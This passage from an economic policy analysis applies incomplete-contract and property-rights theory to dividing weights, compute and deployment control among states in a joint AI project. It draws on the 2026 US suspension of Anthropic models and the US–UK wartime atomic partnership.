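The procedure for making offers matters too. Suppose a coin toss decides which member makes a single final offer. A would offer B 5, while B would offer A 70 and keep 30. B would get 17.5 on average, the same as under the original rule, even though both alternatives end the talks. De Meza and Lockwood mention this possibility but think the procedure is hard to justify.

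### Why talks can fail

Both rules assume that the members reach an agreement, but they may not if one of them knows something the other does not. Suppose A thinks there is an 80% chance that B's fallback is 5 and a 20% chance that it is 25, and A can make one final offer. Offering 25 secures an agreement and leaves A with 75. Offering 5 gives A 95 if B accepts and 70 if it refuses, an average of 90. A therefore offers 5, and the talks fail one time in five, although an agreement would have added 5 to the members' combined payoff. B could announce that its fallback is 25, but it would have a reason to say so even if its fallback were 5.

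Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* considers causes of war including miscalculation through lack of information and disagreement about relative power. Members of an AI project would have many things to hide from one another, such as a military programme or how much of a partner's know-how they have already copied.

Haggling can also use up the gains. Hart (2007), in *Hold-up, Asset Ownership, and Reference Points*, contrasts the property-rights theory, in which parties avoid such losses by bargaining, with transaction-cost economics, which treats them as a main reason for companies to merge. Delay does more harm if a model soon becomes obsolete. If each month of talks reduced the value of cooperation by 5 and left the fallbacks unchanged, the 25 that an agreement adds would be gone in five months.

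People may also resent the terms. Hart and Moore (2008), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, suppose that a contract shapes what each side feels entitled to. A party that gets less than that still does what a court could enforce, but withholds cooperation that a court couldn't. For example, an aggrieved wedding caterer might skimp on the cake's ingredients or refuse to discuss last-minute worries.

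Suppose a buyer values a product at 100 and the seller can supply it at no cost. In the standard theory, they can leave the price open, and one side can pay in advance for the power to hold up the other later, much like A's payment to B. In the 2008 model, the buyer feels entitled to pay nothing and the seller feels entitled to charge 100. Whatever price they choose, their disappointments add up to 100. If each retaliates by doing damage worth a fifth of its own disappointment, they lose 20 in total. If the damage were greater than the disappointment, they would not trade.

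Fixing the price at the start avoids the quarrel only while circumstances stay fairly normal. If they change a great deal, Hart expects one party to demand new terms, and the two may then settle into a "cold but correct relationship" that produces less. In the illustrative example, his model suggests that resentment gives B some protection. Suppose that holding B up would reduce the value of cooperation from 100 to 90. A would then get 77.5 by holding B up, so A will keep to any treaty that leaves it at least that much. A treaty can therefore safely promise B up to 22.5, compared with 17.5 if resentment did not reduce the value. If a treaty promised B 30, A would be left with only 70, so A would hold B up and B would get only 12.5.

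This protection depends on B's goodwill being worth something to A. If B is dispensable, A may lose very little by offending it. But if resentment destroyed more than a quarter of the value, the members would do better apart and the project would end.

*Contracts as Reference Points–Experimental Evidence* (Hart, Fehr and Zehnder, 2011) provides some of the evidence for resentment. In its experiment, flexible contracts led to significant retaliation of this kind, and rigid ones to much less. How far this applies to governments is uncertain. They may be better at hiding their feelings, but they also have voters who can take offence.

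Even a modest risk that talks fail changes what B should accept. If they fail one time in five when A owns everything, B's average return is 15, and it needs 15 in advance instead of 12.5. The risk also makes the two treaties that each gave B a share of 22.5 differ in value, since B can expect an average of 21 with a fallback of 15 but only 19 with a fallback of 5.

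## Weights, compute and deployment decisions as things to own

So far in the example, member A has owned the whole joint AI, as if it were a single machine like the harvester. A treaty can also give the weights, the compute and the deployment decisions to different parties. The value of each depends on whether its owner can exclude others in practice.

### Weights

Whoever holds the only copy of the weights can exclude others almost completely. Users send requests to a server and receive answers but never the weights, so the holder can serve a million people and cut off any one of them within seconds. A single leak ends this control. The owner may still forbid others to use the stolen copy, but it works as well as the original and the owner may not know who has it. Because weights are easy to copy, members could also agree to hold one copy each, which they couldn't do with a physical asset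 such as a yacht.

A member that has the weights but no compute can do very little with them, while the owner of a data centre without the weights can still run another model or rent out the chips. Under Hart and Moore's Proposition 8, two assets that are useful only together should have a common owner. Weights and compute meet only half of this condition, and the weights can run in any data centre that is large enough.

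Weights also go out of date quickly. In early April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, predicted that many other companies would have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months. Anthropic released a stronger model one week later. Someone with a permanent right to the weights of Mythos Preview would have had the best available model for about two months.

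The weights also embody the work of everyone who contributed to them. Suppose B's linguists spend a year writing and correcting training examples. Their examples adjust the same weights as everyone else's, so B cannot separate out its contribution and withdraw it. The model works just as well if the linguists never return. This is a nearly pure case of embodied investment, and it is one of the main arguments for joint ownership.

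Researchers develop know-how about which mixtures of data work, how to rescue a training run that is going wrong and which promising ideas have already failed. Outsiders can recover little of this from the finished weights, and the researchers take it with them when they leave. A can manage without it while the current model is good enough, but will miss it when it trains the next one. B's bargaining position is therefore probably weakest just after a training run and strongest just before the next, unless its researchers have written everything down.

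### Sharing know-how with an owner

Know-how protects B only until its researchers explain it to someone. *A Theory of Firm Boundaries and Knowledge Sharing* (Fadeev and Powell, 2026) uses property-rights theory to study this problem. In the paper's example, two carmakers, each with a secret technique, want to build a car together, which requires a specialised plant. Once either carmaker learns the other's secret, it can use it in its other models, and no contract can prevent this.

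If only the plant's owner makes the production decisions, it can use its own secret technique without revealing it, but the other carmaker has to explain its technique to the owner. If instead both carmakers must know both techniques to build the car, but only the plant's owner can exploit them elsewhere, the owner can safely explain its technique and the other carmaker still can't. In both cases, ownership protects the owner's knowledge but exposes the other carmaker's, so the other carmaker withholds some of what it knows and the car is worse as a result.

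In the formal model, a party that misuses a secret gains if it has understood the secret correctly and loses if it has not. For example, if the gain is 10 and the loss is 30, misuse is worthwhile only if the party is more than 75% sure of what it has learned. Its partner can safely explain the secret only up to that level of precision, which Fadeev and Powell call a safety threshold. They show that the lowest threshold among a project's tasks determines how well the whole project can do, because every task has to succeed.

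A project where A holds the compute fits the case in which only the plant's controller can exploit a secret. B has closed its own programme, and a training secret is of little use without a large cluster, so A can explain its methods to B's engineers at low risk, unless the engineers pass them to a third country. B's engineers take a much greater risk when they explain their own methods, because A could use those methods in models it builds for itself.

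A binding promise not to misuse secrets would solve the problem whoever owned the plant, but the model assumes that nobody can enforce one. The other solution is to separate the power to produce from the power to exploit. Fadeev and Powell mention General Motors, which spun off its parts supplier Delphi after rival carmakers had been reluctant to share designs with a GM subsidiary. The AI counterpart would be a laboratory that no member owns and that has no products of its own to improve with what it learns.

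### Compute

Two members cannot use the same chip at the same time. This makes compute easier to divide by contract than the weights, because a treaty can allot B 10% of the chip-hours and B can count the hours it receives. It also means that if A takes extra hours in an emergency, the other members lose them.

The state where a data centre stands can cut the power, send in the police or order the operator's employees to refuse a foreign member's requests, and it needs neither technical skill nor ownership of the chips to do so.

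Compute also keeps its value longer than weights do. Chips stay useful for several years, so one data centre can train several generations of models. A member that loses access to one set of weights may recover when the next model arrives, but a member without compute faces the same problem in every generation. Compute is also hard to replace. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, in *Access is Not Safety*, point out that a partnership does not produce chips, and they expect Europe to stay well behind the United States in AI compute through 2030.

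### Five deployment decisions

Deployment involves at least five decisions, which require different resources.

| Decision | What a party needs to carry it out | Can the members undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | Weights and some compute | Yes, by stopping |
| Changing the model | Weights, more compute and training expertise | Yes, if they keep the earlier version |
| Setting its goals and limits | Control of the last round of training, or of the filters around the model | Usually |
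| Releasing the weights | One copy and an internet connection | No |
| Training a successor | A great deal of compute, researchers and usually the current model | Only in part, because what the researchers learn remains |

The last column gives the members a reason to treat the decisions differently. They might let each member run the model for its own hospitals without asking anyone, but want everyone's agreement before releasing the weights publicly.

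Developers already separate some of these decisions. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defending software. Some of Fable 5's limits come from classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. A party could therefore set limits of this kind without holding the weights.

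Such a party can affect everyone who uses the model. After the US government objected to a technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. In a joint project, a filter that one member insisted on could make the model less useful to every other member's programmers.

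A party can hold a control right over an AI's actions without owning the AI or the computer system in which it acts. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, consider a user who wants an AI agent to make bookings through her account on a website. She is already allowed to make them by hand, so the question is who decides whether software may do it for her. They define a delegation right as an account holder's authority to let an automated proxy use her privileges. She can withdraw this permission at any time, and the agent can do only what she could do herself.

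In Zhang and Xu's model, the user, the agent's provider and the platform invest first and then divide the gains by the Shapley value. If the platform controls delegation, it can threaten to block the agent after the user and provider have adapted their work to it, so they invest too little. If the user controls it, the provider has too little reason to prevent harm to other people. Zhang and Xu prefer a third arrangement, in which the platform must admit any agent that meets checkable standards and may refuse the rest. In their simulations, this can waste less than either alternative, but they use assumed values and do not estimate the effects in any real dispute.

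A treaty could include a similar right. B might be entitled to have the joint model read its hospitals' scans on A's chips, without ever receiving the weights, and A could refuse only if B broke stated conditions. But the website's owner has to respect a user's rights because a court can enforce them. If no court can enforce the treaty, anyone who has the weights and enough compute can carry out all five decisions, including those the treaty assigns to someone else.

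### Title and possession

Legal title is a legally recognised right to an asset, and possession is physical control over it. If a farmer refused to return a trailer that his neighbour had left in his barn, she would have title and he would have possession, and a court could make him give it back. Similarly, the member that owns a joint model's weights may not own the chips they are stored on.

Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that a treaty makes B the sole owner of the weights and A the sole owner of the compute. If talks fail and A respects B's title, A must use its chips without the joint model and can get 35. B has nothing to run the weights on, so its fallback is still 5. Under the original bargaining rule, B's share of the 100 is 35, which is more than its stand-alone value of 30. B's title is valuable, even though B can't use the weights alone, because it stops A from using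 them.

If A would run the weights anyway, its fallback is 70 again and B's share is back to 17.5. Let *q* be the probability that A would respect B's title after a breakdown. Then

*B's share = 17.5 + 17.5 × q*

B reaches its stand-alone value only if *q* is at least about 0.71. *q* has to be the probability after talks have failed, when A has the most to gain from ignoring the title, so years of good behaviour while the partners were getting on would be weak evidence about it.

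### The June 2026 episode

In June 2026 the United States showed how quickly a host government can override a developer's decisions about access. On 2 June Anthropic announced that about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries, would receive Mythos Preview once they met its security requirements. It released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. The government cited national security and told the company to suspend access to its two new models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The letter did not explain the concern in detail. Fortune (2026) identified the sender as the Commerce Department, acting under export controls. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real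 time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It disagreed with the order but complied the same day.

The order did not end all access to earlier models. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, still had Mythos Preview a week later. On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic still had to arrange with the government for its wider group of partners, including foreign ones, to get access to Mythos 5.

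Accounts differ about what European bodies had lost, but in June the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, probably had a promise of Mythos 5 and could not use it. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey write that ENISA and NATO gained access to Mythos 5 on 2 June, but Anthropic's announcement that day concerned Mythos Preview, and Mythos 5 came out a week later. Constantin reported that the order cut ENISA off, but an EU spokesman confirmed only on 10 September that the agency had received access to Mythos 5, after a period of negotiation, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Anthropic had promised that access three months earlier, and a newer version, Mythos 5.1, was still closed to the agency, as Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reported.

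If rivals take 6 to 12 months to catch up with a leading model, ENISA's three-month wait took up between a quarter and a half of that period.

### What a foreign co-owner's title would have been worth

If a European government had owned 30% of Mythos 5, with the weights on servers in the United States, its engineers would still have lost access. The order applied to people by nationality, with no exception even for the company's own staff. Using the model through an American subsidiary might not have helped. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that indirect use by foreign employees, contractors or affiliates can also count as an export.

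The co-owner would still have had its vote, but could not have used it to authorise something the host had made illegal. It would also have kept its cash-flow rights, but these would have brought in nothing from Fable 5 for nearly three weeks, because Anthropic had suspended every customer. In a longer dispute, with American customers back, the co-owner might have kept collecting its 30% from a model it could not use. That would be some compensation for a financial investor, but not much for a government that wanted to find the flaws in its power grid's software.

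A copy in a European data centre would have been worth much more in those weeks. The American government could have forbidden Anthropic to support that copy, but could not have switched it off by giving an order to a company in California. But running it might have broken American export law, and a government that buys American chips may not want to take that risk. The copy would also have started to go out of date immediately, and its owner would have wanted Mythos 5.1 by September.

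The episode is an imperfect guide to how a host government would treat a joint project, because Anthropic is a private American company and no treaty protected its foreign users. Breaking a treaty would probably harm a host more than restricting a commercial service. But a host would have the same legal power over the staff of a joint laboratory on its territory, and the same national security reasons for using it. The concern also turned out to be modest. The order rested on a report in which Fable 5 identified flaws, and Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same ones. If a host will act on such evidence, its partners cannot assume that it will wait for a real emergency.

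Anthropic could not separate foreign users of Fable 5 from American users, so the order cut off both groups, and both got the model back at the same time. Mythos 5 had a short list of known partners, so Americans could be readmitted first while foreign partners waited. The two models also differed in how dangerous they were, so this comparison proves little by itself, but it fits the bargaining theory, in which B is safer if A cannot shut B out without losing the model too.

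### Enforcement between states

Hart and Moore assume that the control structure can be enforced, which is much less safe to assume for states than for firms. In *Contracting States*, Alexander Cooley and Hendrik Spruyt (2009) apply the theory of incomplete contracts to agreements that divide or transfer sovereign powers, including agreements on overseas military bases. A foreign power may have the right to use a base while the host country keeps the residual control rights. Once the foreign power has built runways and docks that it cannot take home, the host can demand higher payments or impose tighter conditions.

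In 1947 the United States obtained the right to use bases in the Philippines for 99 years. The two governments later shortened the term to end in 1991, and that year the Philippine Senate rejected a new treaty. American forces left their naval base at Subic Bay in 1992, although the United States was by far the stronger country. A host state can therefore prevail over a stronger one, at least when the stronger state is unwilling to use force. Similarly, a small member of a joint AI project that hosts the data centre may have more control over it than a large member that legally owns it.

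Cooley and Spruyt also show that incomplete agreements between states can last. The members of the European Union left many questions open and gave common institutions the power to settle them. National courts apply the rulings of the EU's Court of Justice, so a government that defies a ruling may come into conflict with its own judges. This should make *q* higher for a project among EU members than for one hosted elsewhere. The protection is weaker where B would most need it, because a host would most likely cite national security, which the EU treaties leave to each member state.

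Where no court can enforce B's title, its strength depends on what A would lose by ignoring it. In the example, running B's weights after a breakdown raises A's fallback from 35 to 70, a gain of 35. The title holds only if A would lose more than 35 in other ways by ignoring it, such as through retaliation or the loss of future partners. The European Commission responded to the June order with a public warning, which Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) reported two days later. In its account of how the controls were lifted, Anthropic describes new safeguards and work with American officials but does not mention European pressure.

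Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy advise countries to seek a stronger form of leverage, a position in the AI supply chain that would make the United States reluctant to cut them off. For B, this could be a factory that makes an essential part for A's data centres. B can keep the factory open when it joins, although it has to close its laboratory. But A can look for another supplier, so the factory protects B only while A would find it hard to replace.

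## Sole ownership

The simplest treaty would give the weights, the compute and the deployment decisions to one owner. If that owner is A, B gets 17.5, below its stand-alone value of 30. But having a single owner has advantages, and B's position depends a good deal on who the owner is.

### The case for one owner

A sole owner can act without asking anyone. If engineers discover that the joint model can help somebody design a virus, the owner can switch it off the same day, while a council may need days to assemble a quorum. The Grossman–Hart–Moore model leaves out this advantage because it assumes that parties can bargain without delay or expense. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, compares fast AI development to a military campaign, which depends on the judgement of commanders in the field because it can't be run by regulation. He adds that the outcome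 then depends more on the values and competence of the people in charge.

A single owner also prevents deadlock. If A owns everything and talks fail, the members still make 75 in total, compared with 25 if they could use the assets only by agreement.

Another argument for sole ownership is based on incentives, and it gets stronger as the number of members grows. Suppose eleven members all make investments that are useless without the joint assets, but no member is indispensable to the others. Hart and Moore show that under the best control structures, the fractions that investors keep of the value they add always sum to half the number of investors plus a half, which is 6 for eleven members. A sole owner keeps everything it adds, and the other ten keep half each. If all eleven vote instead, each keeps 6/11, or about 0.55. Voting therefore barely improves the incentives of the other ten and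 nearly halves the leading member's. If the leading member's work matters as much as everyone else's combined, that member should be the owner.

This calculation covers only investments in people's skills, not improvements to the weights.

### Does AI favour central control?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that it does, and their model of a headquarters and two local managers shows when. Let *λ* be the number of times more productive a manager's extra investment becomes when headquarters directs both managers' equipment together. Let *α* be the fraction of the investment's ordinary return that the manager could get without headquarters. Central ownership is then certain to produce the larger total if

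*λ > 1 + 3α*

A manager who could get half the return alone has an *α* of ½, so coordination must make the investment more than 2.5 times as productive. For a manager who can do nothing alone, any gain from coordination is enough. A member that has closed its laboratory can do almost nothing alone, so in this model, too, B's decision to join weakens the case for giving it control.

Headquarters can coordinate only as much as it can keep track of. If there are *N* local managers and headquarters can follow the affairs of *K* of them, the condition becomes

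*λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)]*

With ten managers and an *α* of ½, *λ* must exceed about 3.2 if headquarters can follow five of them, but only 1.6 if it can follow all ten. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise *K*, the number of managers headquarters can follow, because a model can read far more reports than head-office staff can.

They find early signs of this in American retailing. In the 1980s the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. The four largest retailers' share of the market rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today. These examples mostly involve older technology, and chains can grow for many other reasons. The shops also belonged to companies whose head offices could already give them orders, whereas the members of a joint AI project have to negotiate that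 authority.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some decisions will stay local, for example where cases are too rare to provide much data or where the law requires a person to be present. They also think local decisions may work better in periods of turbulence and innovation, which probably describes most of a frontier AI project's life. Their conditions concern the organisation's total output and do not establish which country should be the headquarters or how the others can hold it to account.

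### Choosing the owner

B could own everything instead of A. Suppose that B, which has fewer specialists of its own, could make 40 alone with the joint assets, while A could make 20 without them. An agreement adds 40, split equally, so B gets 60 and A gets 40. That is 10 less than A's stand-alone value of 50, so B must pay A at least 10 in advance. B can afford up to 30 out of its gains, if it can raise the cash.

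Sole ownership by B is by far the safest arrangement for B, provided that the data centre is also on B's territory. But A would invest less, because it would need B's permission to use the assets and would keep only half of the value its improvements added. B's ownership therefore makes most sense if B's people do the work that matters most and that no contract can specify. A larger state may also refuse to depend on a smaller one for its most powerful technology, whatever the payment.

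The members could also hand the assets to a neutral body, such as a new international organisation. Suppose this body bargains for itself, as a company would. It can make nothing alone, 70 with A, 40 with B and 100 with both. Without it, A and B together can make only 25. The three can join in six different orders. The body adds 75 in the two orders where it comes last, 50 when it follows A alone, 35 when it follows B alone and nothing in the two where it comes first. Its Shapley value, the average over the six orders, is about 39.

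| Owner of everything (illustrative) | A's share | B's share | Neutral body's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82.5 | 17.5 | – |
| B | 40 | 60 | – |
| A self-interested neutral body | 42 | 19 | 39 |
| *Stand-alone value* | *50* | *30* | – |

B gets slightly more than it would if A were the owner, but both members now do worse than if they had stayed out. Together they get 61, compared with 80 from separate programmes. The body would have to pay them 19 upfront to persuade them to join, but a new organisation has only the money its members give it.

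Hart and Moore similarly conclude, as a corollary of Proposition 9, that an outside party should have no control rights, because it would take part of the return on other people's investments and contribute nothing to them. They define an outside party as one that is economically independent of the others, so that bringing it into a group adds only what it would have earned anyway. Under the body's ownership, A would again keep only half of what its improvements added. If B trained engineers whose skill was useful only when both members and the body cooperated, B would keep a third of the benefit, compared with half if A were the owner.

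If the parties cannot assign ownership by lottery, though, an outsider's casting vote can be useful. Suppose two investors both need an asset but do not need each other. If one of them owns it, the owner keeps all of the value its own investment adds, and the other investor keeps half of the value it adds. If the two investors and an outsider decide by majority, each investor keeps two-thirds of the value it adds. Even then, the outsider should not be the sole owner of an asset that an investor cannot work without.

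A trustee would be different, because it holds property for the benefit of others and must follow rules. A treaty could require the trustee to run the model for both members at cost, which would leave it no right to demand 39 for itself. But its rules would be another incomplete contract. If a member asks to train a successor model and the rules do not cover the request, the trustee's director has to decide. She will probably listen to whoever appointed her, can dismiss her or pays the electricity bill. If that is A, B is in much the same position as if A were the owner, and if A and B must agree on her instructions, they in effect own the assets jointly.

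A trustee could still be worth having, because B's engineers could share their methods with it more safely than with A. But the government of whichever country housed the trustee's data centre could give it orders, as the American government did with Anthropic.

### When nobody can be shut out

So far, the owner has been able to shut the others out of the benefits, but some benefits of a joint project can't be withheld. If A's researchers make the model less likely to help terrorists, B's citizens are safer too, even if B has paid nothing. This kind of safety is a public good, meaning that one party can benefit from it without leaving less for others, and nobody can exclude anyone from it.

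Besley and Ghatak (2001), in *Government Versus Private Ownership of Public Goods*, find that the party that values a public good most should own it, even if another party does all the investing. In their example, a government can improve a school at a cost of 2, and the improvement is worth 1 to the government and 5 to a charity that cares about the children. The charity has money but cannot make the improvement itself. No contract can specify the school's quality, so the two bargain after the government has decided whether to invest.

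If the government owns the school and has made the improvement, it will keep the improved school going whether or not the charity pays, since that is worth 1 to it. The charity then gets its 5 without paying. The government foresees this and does not invest, because it would spend 2 to gain 1. If the charity owns the school, it cannot finish the project without the government, so both get nothing if talks fail. They split the total of 6 equally, with the charity paying the government 2. The government makes the improvement because it spends 2 and gets 3.

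More generally, before costs,

*investor's return = ½ × [(both valuations added) × (quality if they agree) + (investor's valuation − partner's) × (quality if they do not)]*

The second part is negative for an investor that cares less than its partner. Such an investor therefore gains more from investing if little of its work would survive a breakdown, and in the model less survives when the partner is the owner. This reverses the usual advice to give an asset to the party that has to invest. The result depends on ownership staying fixed. If talks broke down and the charity could hand the school to the government, the government would finish the project and the charity would again get its 5 for nothing.

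The school's figures can also apply to safety testing in a joint AI project. Suppose that A's staff can develop better tests at a cost of 2, and that these are worth 1 to A and 5 to B. B might care more because A receives most of the income from releasing models quickly. If A controls the safety decisions, it will use any tests it has developed whether or not B contributes, so B has no reason to contribute. A then does not develop the tests, because they cost 2 and are worth only 1 to A. If B controls those decisions but needs A's staff to finish the work, B pays 2 and A develops the tests.

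This is a good argument for treating safety separately from the rest of the project, but it has limits. The two members may disagree about what safety means, with one worried about biological weapons and the other about political propaganda. Besley and Ghatak find that when such differences are large enough, ownership by the party that cares most may no longer be best. The investor may also need to be the owner if its work mainly produces private benefits, such as lower costs. Halonen-Akatwijuka (2010), in *Nature of Human Capital, Technology and Ownership of Public Goods*, adds that if some parties are indispensable, the best choice of owner depends on their skills and the technology as well as on how much each party values the result.

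Control over safety also brings some control over income. If B can stop a release on safety grounds, it can call a profitable model unsafe until A offers better terms. A treaty that gave B this power would need to define the grounds for refusal narrowly, but it is hard to specify in advance what makes a model dangerous.

Most deployment decisions do not involve public goods, because whoever controls the servers can withhold computing time from hospitals, licences from companies or help with military planning. The ordinary property-rights theory therefore applies. Publicly released weights are closer to a public good, since nobody can take them back. But the public-goods version of the theory assumes that both parties want the project and differ in how much, so it is of little use if B thinks a public release would benefit the world and A thinks it would be a disaster.

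### Shares without control

A sole owner could compensate the other members with shares in the income. Bostrom's open global investment proposal takes this idea furthest. One or more companies would develop artificial general intelligence under a host government's regulation, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. Bostrom suggests that one country might hold up to perhaps 20% of a single American company. He argues that company law is older and better tested than any institution invented for AI, and that powerful people who own shares will have a personal reason to oppose nationalisation.

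The shares need not carry equal votes. Bostrom's illustration has three classes, with one, ten and 1,000 votes per share. Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founders hold one share with 1,000 votes, and the other 99 shares carry one vote each. A country with 20 of those 99 shares would receive 20% of the profits but have under 2% of the votes, compared with the founders' 91%. Bostrom thinks both profits and votes should ideally be spread widely, but he notes that the United States can already cap foreign ownership of defence companies and restrict foreign investors' votes and access to information.

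The host government could still block products or stop the company from developing more advanced models until they met its standards. Bostrom proposes several protections against outright seizure, including treaties, public pledges and placing some of the data centres abroad. These protect the shareholders' property better than their access. He expects a host may restrict sales to other countries for military reasons, and that rival states might continue their own programmes even if they held many shares and trusted the host to respect them. He says the participation now available is certainly not enough to make America's rivals give up their programmes, although it might make those programmes less urgent. That is a serious limitation for a country in B's position, which has to give up its programme first.

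Giving B shares could in principle make up its shortfall. When A owns everything, B needs another 12.5, which is about 15% of A's gain of 82.5. But much of that gain may be better public services or a stronger army, which pay no dividends. If only half of the gain were money, B would need about 30% of that money.

Iran's stake in Eurodif, a uranium enrichment company with a plant at Tricastin in southern France, shows that a part-owner can keep its financial claim on a joint venture but lose the use of what it produces. In the mid-1970s Iran acquired an indirect 10% stake through a joint company with the French and lent $1 billion towards construction, expecting a share of the enriched uranium in return. After the 1979 revolution the new government cut back the nuclear programme and stopped its payments. When Iran later asked for uranium, France refused to supply it. The two governments settled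 their financial dispute in 1991, and Iran got its loan back with interest and kept its shares, but it never received the uranium. Because Iran had stopped paying first, this was not simply a case of a host exploiting a faithful partner.

### Britain and the wartime bomb project

Britain's part in the American atomic bomb project is a close precedent for B's choice. In 1941, a British committee predicted that a bomb might be ready by the end of 1943. A year later, according to Brown's *U.S.-UK Nuclear Cooperation After 50 Years*, Britain had neither the steel nor the skilled workers for even a pilot plant to separate uranium. John Anderson, the minister in charge, called Britain's early research "a dwindling asset". Churchill asked the Americans to resume cooperation in February 1943 and had to ask again in March, according to the State Department's *List of papers*.

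Roosevelt and Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement* in August 1943. Its preamble called duplicating large plants on both sides of the Atlantic "improvident", so the plants would be in the United States, which bore most of the expense. Each country agreed not to use the bomb against third parties, or give them information about it, without the other's consent. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would allocate scarce materials and settle questions about the agreement's interpretation.

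The agreement gave Britain much weaker rights over the plants. Scientists working on the same problems would exchange information fully, but the two countries would arrange case by case how to share information about building and running large plants. The American president would decide the terms on which Britain could share in any postwar industrial benefits. Britain could therefore veto the use of the weapon, but the United States kept most of the residual control over the means of making it.

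The consent clause worked at first. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945) show that on 4 July 1945 a British field marshal told the committee that his government agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan. This was an easy test of the clause, because both governments wanted the same thing.

The harder test came when Britain decided to make its own fissile material and needed to know how to build the plants. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson from about 1953, describes the dispute. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed that full collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat until both sides ended it. In November 1945 their successors, Truman and Attlee, and the Canadian prime minister signed a promise of "full and effective cooperation". Attlee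 argued that Britain had voluntarily given up work at home during the war and was now entitled to help with its new programme. Truman replied that the promise covered only basic science, and that he had never understood it to include plutonium reactor designs.

B could end up making almost the same argument as Attlee. Britain had given up its separate effort for the sake of the joint project, and the text it relied on did not specify what it was owed afterwards. American officials also doubted, on security grounds, that it was wise to help build plutonium reactors in a country so exposed to attack.

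Congress then settled much of the question with the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, which prohibited sharing information about the industrial use of atomic energy with other nations, including Britain, until Congress was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed. The Quebec Agreement was still secret, and the UK Parliament's official treaty record for it, *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943), lists no published text before 1954. Few members of Congress could have known about the promise to Britain, but the effect on Britain was the same as if they had broken it deliberately.

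Uranium ore was different, because the two countries bought it together. A joint agency set up in 1944 tried to gain exclusive control of deposits wherever they were, according to committee minutes in the State Department files. From July 1946 the partners divided new supplies equally. Britain had no large reactors running yet, so ore piled up there while the American programme ran short. In November 1947 the United States decided to reopen negotiations. Its aims, according to Arneson, included reducing the British stockpile and getting a satisfactory share of the ore from the Belgian Congo.

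The ore had given Britain leverage because the United States needed the ore and could not quickly replace it. In the settlement of January 1948, Britain gave up most of this leverage for rather little. The new arrangement replaced the Quebec Agreement, including its consent clause. From then on the United States consistently received most of the available ore, and British stocks fell to what current operations required. In return, the partners would share information in areas that the committee chose, as far as each country's laws allowed. They agreed on nine areas, which the Americans interpreted more narrowly than Britain wanted. In 1949 a minister told Parliament that cooperation was "not regulated by formal agreements" but by arrangements the committee made from time to time (Hansard, 1949).

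Britain may still have been right to join in 1943. It could not have built a bomb during the war, so its stand-alone value was probably low, and its scientists came home with knowledge that no law could remove. Britain tested its own bomb in October 1952. A country that closes an AI programme may find it harder to recover, because AI know-how goes out of date much faster and other members may have absorbed its researchers.

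The loss of the consent clause soon mattered too. Under the 1943 agreement, the United States would have needed Britain's consent to use atomic weapons. In 1951 British ministers were pressing the Americans for talks about when they might use these weapons from bases in Britain. The foreign secretary, Herbert Morrison, said it would be very bad if the British learned only after a bomb had fallen that their bases had been used. According to the State Department record, the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, said he could not yet give an answer.

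## Joint ownership by veto or vote

Under the Quebec Agreement, Britain and the United States each had a veto over the use of the atomic bomb. Two partners in an AI project could extend this veto to everything they own together, so that neither may run, change or release the model without the other's consent. This mutual veto is the strictest kind of joint ownership. A larger group would be more likely to decide by vote.

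### Why the theory rejects a second veto

Hart and Moore conclude that no more than one party should have a veto over an asset (Proposition 4). This follows from their Proposition 3, that however the parties split into two camps, one camp or the other should control each asset.

Suppose A, B and a third member, C, share a data centre, and A and B each have a veto. If A and C fall out with B, nobody can use it, because A and C lack B's consent and B lacks A's. Suppose the rule then changes so that A and C can use the data centre without B. B loses no right it could have exercised alone. A's skill at running the data centre is now useful even after a split with B, so A has more reason to develop it, and C has more reason to develop its own. B's incentive doesn't change, because A and C could never use B's skills without B. Some parties therefore invest more, nobody invests less, and by Proposition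 1 the total surplus does not fall.

The same reasoning applies to any split of the parties into two camps that leaves an asset idle. When two parties hold vetoes, such a split is always possible because each can be in a different camp, so two vetoes cannot improve on the alternative.

B loses some bargaining power through the change, but Hart and Moore assume it is compensated for this at date 0. A member that may never receive the compensation would want a veto mainly to protect its bargaining power, and the proof does not account for this.

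### Effort that stays in the weights

The proof also assumes that nobody can use B's investment without B. In a footnote, Hart and Moore consider a case where this is false, in which two parties build a physical asset to sell at date 1. If one of them owns it and receives all the proceeds, the other has no reason to work on it, so joint ownership with the proceeds split may be better.

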